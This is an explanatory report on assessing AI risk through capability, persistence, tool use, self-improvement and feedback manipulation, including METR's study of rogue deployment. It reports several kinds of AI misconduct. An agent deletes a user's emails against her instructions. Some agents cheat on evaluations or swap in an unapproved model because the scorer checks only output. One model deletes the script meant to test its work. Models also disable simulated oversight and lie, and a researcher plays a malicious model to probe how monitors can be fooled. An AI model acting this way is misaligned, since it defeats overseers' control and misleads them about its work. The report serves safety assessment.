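# How capability, persistence, tool use, self-improvement and feedback manipulation combine to raise AI risk

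## Five properties of an AI system and why they may matter together

AI risk assessment judges how much harm an AI system could do and what would limit that harm. Five properties, roughly defined here, affect that judgement: capability (how good the system is at its tasks), persistence (how long it keeps at them), tool use (whether it acts through other software), self-improvement (whether it helps to build better AI) and feedback manipulation (whether it raises its own scores without doing the intended work). Researchers disagree about whether a system becomes dangerous mainly because its capability rises or because several of these properties rise together.

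The disagreement has become practical because of agents, which are models that choose actions, carry them out, observe the results and continue without anyone's approval at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by the fact that "they can act". Sometimes they act where nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

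### The model and the system around it

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components that make them usable, such as a chat interface. A language model by itself turns text into more text. It needs surrounding software to recall last week's conversation or send a message.

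Engineers call that surrounding software the harness. It gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and limits. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) says that through the harness the model "produces effects outside the model itself". Memory is whatever the harness stores and feeds back to the model later. Tools are the programs and services the model can operate, and credentials are the passwords and keys that make other software accept its requests. Monitoring means that people or other software check what the system does while it runs.

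An email assistant shows how much these parts matter. If someone pastes a message into a chat window and asks for a reply, the worst likely result is a bad draft, which the person can throw away. If the same model is connected to the mailbox with permission to read, it can leak private correspondence. With permission to send, a mistaken message can go out under the owner's name. With permission to delete, it can destroy records that nobody can restore. The model is the same in each case, but it has more of what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls affordances (opportunities to affect the world) and permissions (authorisation to use them).

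Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Yue had tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue then gave it the real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It instead deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

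Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the real inbox was too large for the prompts that had served as a guardrail in the pilot, and mentions "compaction effects". When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary, which may leave out an instruction. If that is what went wrong, success on the small inbox was poor evidence about the large one, because the small one would not have triggered compaction. The story rests on Yue's own posts, so this diagnosis is tentative, but the stakes clearly differed between the two inboxes.

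Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concludes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also include memory, tools, credentials and environment in what should be assessed. They add that a system restricted to text can still affect the world if people act on its advice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that how people configure a deployment may account for "a large share of the resulting risk profile", though it bases this on an illustrative set-up and not on measurements.

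### Four of the properties

Capability is what a system can achieve on a task when it tries and conditions are good, whereas propensity is what it tends to do in practice. A program that predicts protein structures shows capability on its own, because it stops once it has given its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists such programs, chess engines and programs that detect cancer in medical images as narrow systems that outperform people by a wide margin but are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

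Persistence is the degree to which a system keeps pursuing a task over time, including across failures, resets and separate sessions. An ordinary mail server is very persistent, although it can do little besides handle mail. If a message does not go through, the server retries at intervals, often for days, and resumes where it left off if the machine restarts. It does this without any drive for self-preservation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that scheduled execution and stored memory are enough to keep a process going, and that a long-running process may still be tightly constrained.

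Assessors use "tool use" to mean acting through software or services, such as running code, browsing or sending messages, rather than only producing text. A simple voice assistant regularly uses tools to switch on lights and set timers, but it is weak at reasoning and drops each request once it has carried it out. Tool use is distinct from access, which covers the tools, credentials, networks and people through which a system can affect the world. A model with a calculator and the login for a company's payroll may use the calculator more often, but the payroll login gives it far greater access.

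Self-improvement is a system's contribution to making itself or its successors more capable. A search program that tries thousands of settings for training a neural network and keeps the best makes a modest contribution, though it can do nothing else. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a system that contributes more, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improved algorithms and computing infrastructure, including components that developers use in training AI. The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines as the point where the cycle of AI innovation no longer requires humans. A rating for this property therefore has to record how much of the cycle a system performs, because a simple yes would cover all of these cases.

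Published lists of risk-relevant properties group them differently, and some include others, such as autonomy or strategic skill. The fifth property here, feedback manipulation, is hard to understand without knowing something about how developers train these systems.

### Training by reward, and how a system can manipulate it

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, then refine it, in large part through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The score may come from people who rate the answers, a second model trained to predict those ratings, or a program that checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. On a task with many steps, the algorithm adjusts the model to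 increase the total reward expected over the whole task, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

The developers' intentions affect this procedure only through the score. If they want an agent that books flights but reward it whenever its final message announces a booking, training will favour agents that write the announcement, whether or not a seat exists. Anthropic uses the same example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* to distinguish the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is whether the database contains a reservation. A test can also fail an agent that serves the user well. In one booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution, but it failed the test as written.

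Feedback manipulation means raising the score, reward or approval a system receives by means other than doing the intended task. A system can do this through reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in how people specified or graded the task, or through reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes or records the score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to a company whose reward is profit. Having its lawyers find a legal way around the tax code corresponds to reward hacking, while lobbying legislators to change the code corresponds to tampering.

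A game-playing program can be high on feedback manipulation and low on the other four properties. If its designers award points for picking up bonuses in a racing game, the program may circle the same bonus forever and never finish the race. It races badly, cannot affect anything outside the game, and harms nobody. It does not need a concept of cheating, because training reinforced whatever scored well.

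### Risk, and where harm comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. For example, an email assistant with a one-in-ten chance each year of deleting 500 messages would have an expected loss of 50 messages a year. A second assistant, connected to a whole company's archive, with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of deleting five million messages, would have an expected loss of 500 a year, so the rarer accident carries the greater risk.

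Assessors seldom have good inputs for estimating AI risk. Aviation regulators keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says nobody can yet quantify AI risk with anything like that precision. Assessors often use coarse ratings instead. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) considers an agent that searches the web and writes up research, and rates each hazard from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood. Corrupted memory gets 3 for impact, because wrong facts would spoil the research, but 1 for likelihood, because only an authorised owner can update the memory store. Weak controls on tools get 1 for impact because the agent can take no privileged actions. That last rating depends entirely on the system's access, and would have to rise if the same agent were connected to a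 payment service.

Harm can also arise in different ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of harm largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

- In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker enlists it to attack critical infrastructure.
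- In an accident, which they call a mistake, the system causes harm without registering that it will. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- In misalignment, what the system pursues diverges from what its developers or users intended. Shah and colleagues say that such a system "knowingly" causes harm, but they stretch the word to cover biases that a model has merely absorbed in training.

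They add a category of structural risks, which come from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. They also warn that real cases mix the categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it.

Yue's inbox shows why the sorting is useful, since the same deletions could have different causes that need different fixes. The OECD's entry treats the episode as a malfunction. If the cause was an instruction dropping out of a summary, the episode was an accident that a better harness could prevent. If training had instead taught the agent to put an empty inbox ahead of its owner's instructions, the deletions would be misalignment, and a better summary would not remove the cause.

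### Three views of what makes a system dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see capability as the main source of risk because the other dangerous traits come with it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's central claim is that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's companion site, argues that building AI that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to produce AI that "wants" things, meaning that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has feelings. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares calls success at long tasks without such wants a contradiction, "or at least an extreme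 surprise". An assessor who accepts this view will watch capability above all, and will not expect a highly capable system that seems passive to stay that way.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that an AI system needs both capability and agency to be dangerous. Agency here means pursuing goals by choosing one's own actions, and it involves both persistence and tool use, which the five-property list treats separately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to the combination of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. If so, developers could in principle keep a very capable system safe by leaving out agency, as the paper proposes.

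Sienicki and Sienicki argue that different routes to harm need different combinations of factors. A system with hardly any autonomy can still help a malicious user, and one consequential action can do lasting damage without long operation or clever planning. A misaligned agent that has to evade its operators for months would need far more. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access together in one universal formula, since a factor that is essential on one route may be irrelevant on another.

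Whichever view an assessor starts from, the assessment should produce a risk profile, a judgement about interaction, and a decision. The risk profile rates the system on each property separately because, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, a single total could hide a critical weakness behind improvements elsewhere. The judgement about interaction is whether the effect of one property on risk depends on the level of another. For example, the harm from a mistaken deletion depends on whose archive the agent can reach. The decision is whether to release the system as it is, release it with some property limited, or hold it back.

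## Choosing which properties to assess

An assessor drawing up a risk profile must first decide which properties to rate. Researchers have published many lists, but these agree only in part, largely because they were written to answer different questions. A company about to connect an agent to its servers needs to know what passwords that agent holds, while someone forecasting which future systems might seize power can ignore such details.

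### Lists that describe the system itself

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out to identify the systems to which one argument applies. The argument is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well enough may try to gain it and keep it. Carlsmith looks for three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
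- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power. A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can plan but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

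Carlsmith deliberately does not require the system to be able to modify itself, or to have open-ended goals or any particular opportunity to act. Even a system that only answers questions can qualify. This suits a forecast about a whole class of systems, but an assessor cannot use it to determine which accounts or machines a given system can reach. One of Carlsmith's examples is useful in practice, however. A company could replace its chief executive's planning with several programs, one predicting earnings, another proposing plans and a third checking that the plans are legal. None of the programs would pursue profit by itself, but together they would plan strategically, which an assessor would miss by rating them one at a time.

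*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. These are the degrees to which a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world with no person in between (directness of impact), acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period (long-term planning). For example, a system that can do a literature review given only the topic is more agentic than a search engine, which needs the user to type the queries and pick the papers.

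Chan and colleagues avoid the word "autonomy" because they think it groups different properties together. For example, a factory robot can run for a long time without an operator but affect only the product it is making.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep autonomy as one of four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5. They adapt the autonomy levels from the scale for self-driving cars. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates, and at A.5 it performs every task without oversight. For goal complexity, a system at GC.0 has no goal, one at GC.4 balances many subgoals, and one at GC.5 generates new goals without limit. For generality, a system at G.0 has no ability, one at G.1 has mastered one task, and one at G.5 can do the full range of human cognitive work.

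The fourth dimension, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent with constrained impact gets E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it affects the world only through people, and E.3 if it acts physically. Each step up in impact adds a point. E.3 can therefore describe either complete control of a simulation, which people can often reset, or a small influence on the physical world, which may be irreversible, and an assessor would need to know which. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and say that the weightings may need adjusting.

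Their worked profiles show the benefit of keeping ratings separate. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, gets A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3, so it is no more general but scores one level higher on the other three properties. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4, E.4 and GC.4 but only G.2, since all it does is drive.

### Lists that add the system's circumstances

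Sienicki and Sienicki assess a system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They rate access separately, so two deployments of one model can have different profiles. They distinguish two aspects of autonomy, the freedom an operator grants and how reliably the system uses it, because a system may have broad permissions and still perform badly on long tasks. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond, and to adapt when the first attempt fails. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that it may overlap with capability.

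The five dimensions exclude misalignment and weak safeguards, which are additional factors in models of a route to harm. An assessor can then judge what a system could do without first deciding whether it would try, or whether anything would stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for loss of control. A system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the chance. The environment includes the system's access and permissions, and how critical the systems connected to it are. The report lists seven relevant capabilities, including persuasion, autonomous replication and situational awareness (a system's use of information about itself and its context, such as the fact that someone is testing it).

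### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has applied a three-part list to systems already in use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own and nobody at the company knows about it or has approved it. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

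Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment of means drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and public information about how AI performed in real work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude and probing the company's monitoring.

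METR found that agents' abilities were uneven. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

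On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It also found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. However, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

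80,000 Hours explains how an ordinary task could give a model a motive for a rogue deployment. Developers train models intensively to convince people that they have solved a problem, but give them limited computing resources. A model is more likely to succeed if it takes more resources. In one test, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted in its reasoning that the scorer checked only the output, and it found a free model online and used that instead.

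The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality. Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading Rein's notes. METR judged that the models of the time would have found it very hard to do what Rein did, because they needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

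METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months.

The terms of the exercise weaken it somewhat. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and all of them could redact what they had supplied. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. It still stands by its conclusions, and the main finding is easier to believe because it is not especially flattering to the companies.

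### What the lists leave out

The table sets the six lists against the five properties. Most of the matches are approximate.

| List | Capability | Persistence | Tool use and access | Self-improvement | Feedback manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | All three properties | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not listed |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, in part | Long-term planning, in part | Directness of impact | Not listed | Not listed |
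| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality, goal complexity, part of efficacy | Goal complexity, in part | Part of efficacy | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Capability, strategic competence | Persistence | Access | Discussed outside the list | Not listed; misalignment is a separate factor |
| Bengio and colleagues (safety report) | Seven capabilities | Surviving attempts at shutdown | Deployment environment | Mentioned, not listed | Mentioned, not listed |
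| METR | Means | Means, in part | Means and opportunity | Not listed | Motive |

Autonomy has no column, although several of the lists include it. Chan and colleagues' objection to the word is a good reason to split the property into parts. Persistence and tool use cover most of it, and an assessor can record who has to approve an action under access.

None of the six lists has an entry for self-improvement, so two agents could have identical ratings even if one maintains a shop's website and the other writes training code for a laboratory's next model. A flaw in the second agent's work could carry over into that model, and the ratings would not reflect this difference. The lists may omit self-improvement because it depends on what people use a system for. A model that programs well contributes to better AI only if a developer sets it to work on AI, so a list that already covers capability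 and access might seem to cover self-improvement too.

Some newer frameworks come closer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reserves the top of its five autonomy levels for systems that can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify their own deployment. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes persistence, which keeps a system operating, from adaptation, which lets experience change its later behaviour. For example, a mail server that retries a message for days persists without adapting. But an agent could score low on both scales and still do a great deal to train its successor.

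Some lists also mix what a system can do with what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and oversight evasion as capabilities but defines both as behaviours. The difference matters when interpreting experiments. In one described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. This is good evidence that the models could do these things, but little evidence of how often they would do them during routine office work. Autonomy can also be confused with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, yet notes that most evaluations of it rely on capability benchmarks.

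### Few properties or many

A longer list of properties covers more, but its entries are more likely to overlap. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions. In a hypothetical scoring, autonomous agents total 28 points, an average of 2.33, with autonomy, "temporal coupling", persistence and data sensitivity among the highest. The framework attributes these high scores to the agents' ability to monitor and act continuously, which suggests that several of the scores partly reflect the same ability. If autonomy, temporal coupling and persistence each scored 3 and measured the same thing, counting it once would cut the total from 28 to 22 without making the agent any less dangerous. This double counting does the most harm when the scores are added up. It does less harm in a profile that keeps them separate, though a reader may still take three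 high ratings for three independent warnings.

Borrowing dimensions from a list made for another purpose causes a different problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers seven dimensions, including intent, reach and whether harm follows a linear path, but they describe risks rather than systems. The same model could be involved in both a deliberate attack and an accident, so it has no single rating for intent.

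Very short lists have the opposite weakness. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that risk arises from combinations, so it avoids a single autonomy level where possible. It divides autonomy into task duration, range of possible actions, openness of the environment, delegated authority and the capacity to create subagents. Its scenarios still grade agents from A0 to A4, presumably because a single grade is much easier to use.

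Two properties are worth rating separately if someone can change one without changing the other, since an operator may want to limit only one. This is true even if the properties are correlated. More capable models tend to get longer tasks and wider permissions, so capability, persistence and access will often rise together. But an operator can clear an agent's memory every night or revoke a password without making the model less capable.

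By that test, strategic competence belongs under capability, because no operator can switch it off and leave the model's other abilities intact. But METR found that its agents were excellent at engineering but poor at strategy, and largely for that reason it concluded that they could start a rogue deployment but not sustain it. A single high rating for capability would have hidden this main reason for reassurance. The sensible compromise is to keep capability as one property but record it by type of task, with separate entries for strategy and stealth.

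A property also has to be measurable. Carlsmith does not assume it is easy to tell whether a system is engaging in agentic planning, and leaves the question open for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft with complex, flexible tactics. Access is much easier to measure, since an assessor can find most of it in the system's configuration. Propensities are between the two in difficulty. METR put little weight on benchmarks of propensity or on staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on incidents and on what agents did when tasks became hard.

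### Is feedback manipulation a property, a motive or a symptom?

Feedback manipulation is the hardest of the five properties to classify. The simplest approach is to treat it as observable and count how often it happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) labels behaviour as cheating in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* without necessarily implying any intent to deceive, so two assessors can agree on the count while disagreeing about the cause. Cheating is worth counting whatever its cause because, as AISI points out, it can make an evaluation overstate what a model can do. AISI staff read transcripts by hand to make sure that this has not inflated their published results.

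METR classifies the same behaviour under motive, because a system trained to win approval has a reason to take resources or hide a failure. The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim, since the agents in METR's incidents broke rules to complete their immediate task or to appear to have completed it. Reading a high cheating rate as proof of a hidden long-term plan would go well beyond what METR found.

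The third possibility is that feedback manipulation is a symptom of misalignment. Bengio and colleagues attribute some misalignment to goals that are imperfect proxies for what developers want, and cheating on a test is a good example. If cheating is a symptom, rating a system on both misalignment and feedback manipulation counts the same fault twice. But misalignment is very hard to observe directly, and cheating is one of the few signs of it that an assessor can count.

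These three readings are compatible, so an assessor can start without choosing among them. The profile can record the rate along with the difficulty of the tasks, because a rate measured on easy tasks may be a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. The cause matters more when someone tries to fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring instead of doing the intended task. A lower measured rate after that kind of training may therefore mean that the model is cheating less or only that its cheating is harder to detect.

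## Measuring capability and persistence separately

Capability and persistence are easy to confuse in an agent, because finishing a long task takes both. An agent may leave a project half done because it lacks the skill for the next step, or because it lost track of the project or stopped trying. The remedies differ, so an assessor needs to know the cause. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of capability, does not separate capability from persistence, although its name suggests a measure of endurance.

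### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

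METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they do each task as fast as they can. They start with no knowledge of the project, so they resemble new hires more than people who work with the code every day. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

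A fitted curve turns those scores into a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α is higher for better models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when both sides equal zero, which makes the 50% horizon 2 to the power α/β. With invented values of 3.6 for α and 0.6 for β, that comes to 64 minutes. The same curve gives a 35% chance on tasks twice as long, and an 80% chance only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. Someone who plans to rely on an agent without checking its work needs the stricter figure.

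A model's success rate on individual tasks as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold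 at the earlier rate.

The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

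Nguyen and Fithian found two further weaknesses in the set of 228 tasks that METR was using before November. METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Difficulty for AI also barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

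### Why the tests are running out

Measuring a time horizon reliably requires tasks long enough that the model often fails them. If a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

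The harder tasks behind the November figures postpone the problem, but at the current pace a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing them.

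Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what people do at work, so METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored these designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to work that a program can grade, and an assessor should not extend it to research judgement or strategy.

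### What the time horizon mixes together

Two agents could both have an eight-hour horizon for opposite reasons. One might be able to do every step but lose track of long projects, while the other might keep track and retry patiently but be unable to do the hardest steps. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Recovering from a mistake requires both the skill to fix it and the persistence to continue, but the horizon is based only on whether the agent completes the task.

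A model's horizon can grow greatly without any change in persistence. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so the length it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement would hardly show on a short test, even though the model can now do tasks ten times as long.

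Sinha and colleagues showed that real models do not have a constant error rate, using an experiment that varied only the length of the task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

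The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, even though its length stayed the same. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, against 432 for the next best model. These models are old now, but an assessor can reuse the design to test whether an agent fails because a task is difficult or because it is long.

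Time horizons also depend on test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a horizon of about three minutes for models like GPT-5.5 when they could not write out their reasoning. This figure is not comparable with METR's because the tasks were questions rather than software projects. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted METR-style horizons to a collection of mathematical programming problems, warns against reading such horizons as "measurements of a mechanism". A time horizon is good evidence of capability on one kind of task, but persistence has to be tested separately.

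### How long a run lasts

Persistence covers four things that an operator can often change separately: how long a single run lasts, what the system carries from one run to the next, how it responds when something blocks its task, and whether it continues through resets, shutdown or copying.

Even the length of a run can be measured in several ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), clock time, sessions and changes to the outside world, among others. Its main example is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. The two actions that mattered were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An assessor who logs only time or tokens would miss them.

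The paper also distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number a run actually takes. Repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80 operations, so a long run may indicate poor skill.

The harness affects run length too. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents manage a simulated business for 500 days and try to end with as much cash as possible. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, every model still finished with less cash than it started with, so the length of the task was not the only difficulty. They also changed the harness, moving Claude Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex. Both models then took significantly fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. A rating for run length is therefore valid only for the harness used to measure it.

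### What carries over between runs

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) separates three ideas that people often confuse: how much text a model can take in at once, how many dependent steps a task needs, and what a system remembers over the long term. A booking assistant that remembers a customer's favourite seat has long-term memory, even though each booking takes only a minute. An agent that can take in only a little text at once can still work through a very long task if its harness keeps summarising earlier text. The summaries may leave out an instruction, as may have happened in Yue's inbox.

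Most tests of memory measure recall. One of them, LongMemEval, gives a model dated records of earlier conversations. According to *Work Agents* (2026), its questions require the model to combine several sessions, reason about the order of events or notice that a user's details have changed. But good recall does not show that a system will resume an unfinished task. To test that, an assessor can interrupt a task, open a new session without mentioning it, and see whether the agent resumes it. Repeating the test after clearing the memory store shows whether the agent relied on stored notes.

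*SkillHorizon* (2026) comes closer to real work. It builds long business tasks in seven software environments and uses programs to check the final result. As the workload grew about sixteenfold, all five models fell further behind what the tasks required. They also differed in how they used earlier information after it was compacted into a summary. The experiment tests memory within one long job, but an agent that starts a new session from stored notes depends on the same kind of summary.

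### Refusing to give up on a blocked task

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) tested how seven frontier models behave as administrators of an isolated Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It could end a task at any point by setting an exit flag, which recorded when it gave up. The researchers ran each of four versions of the instructions ten times on each model, for 2,800 tasks in all.

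Two of the models responded differently to difficulty. Grok 4 Fast typically moved on after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks, but the researchers found no cheating in any of the 400. GPT-5.2 kept going and completed up to 75%. In one case it struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the script meant to test the result.

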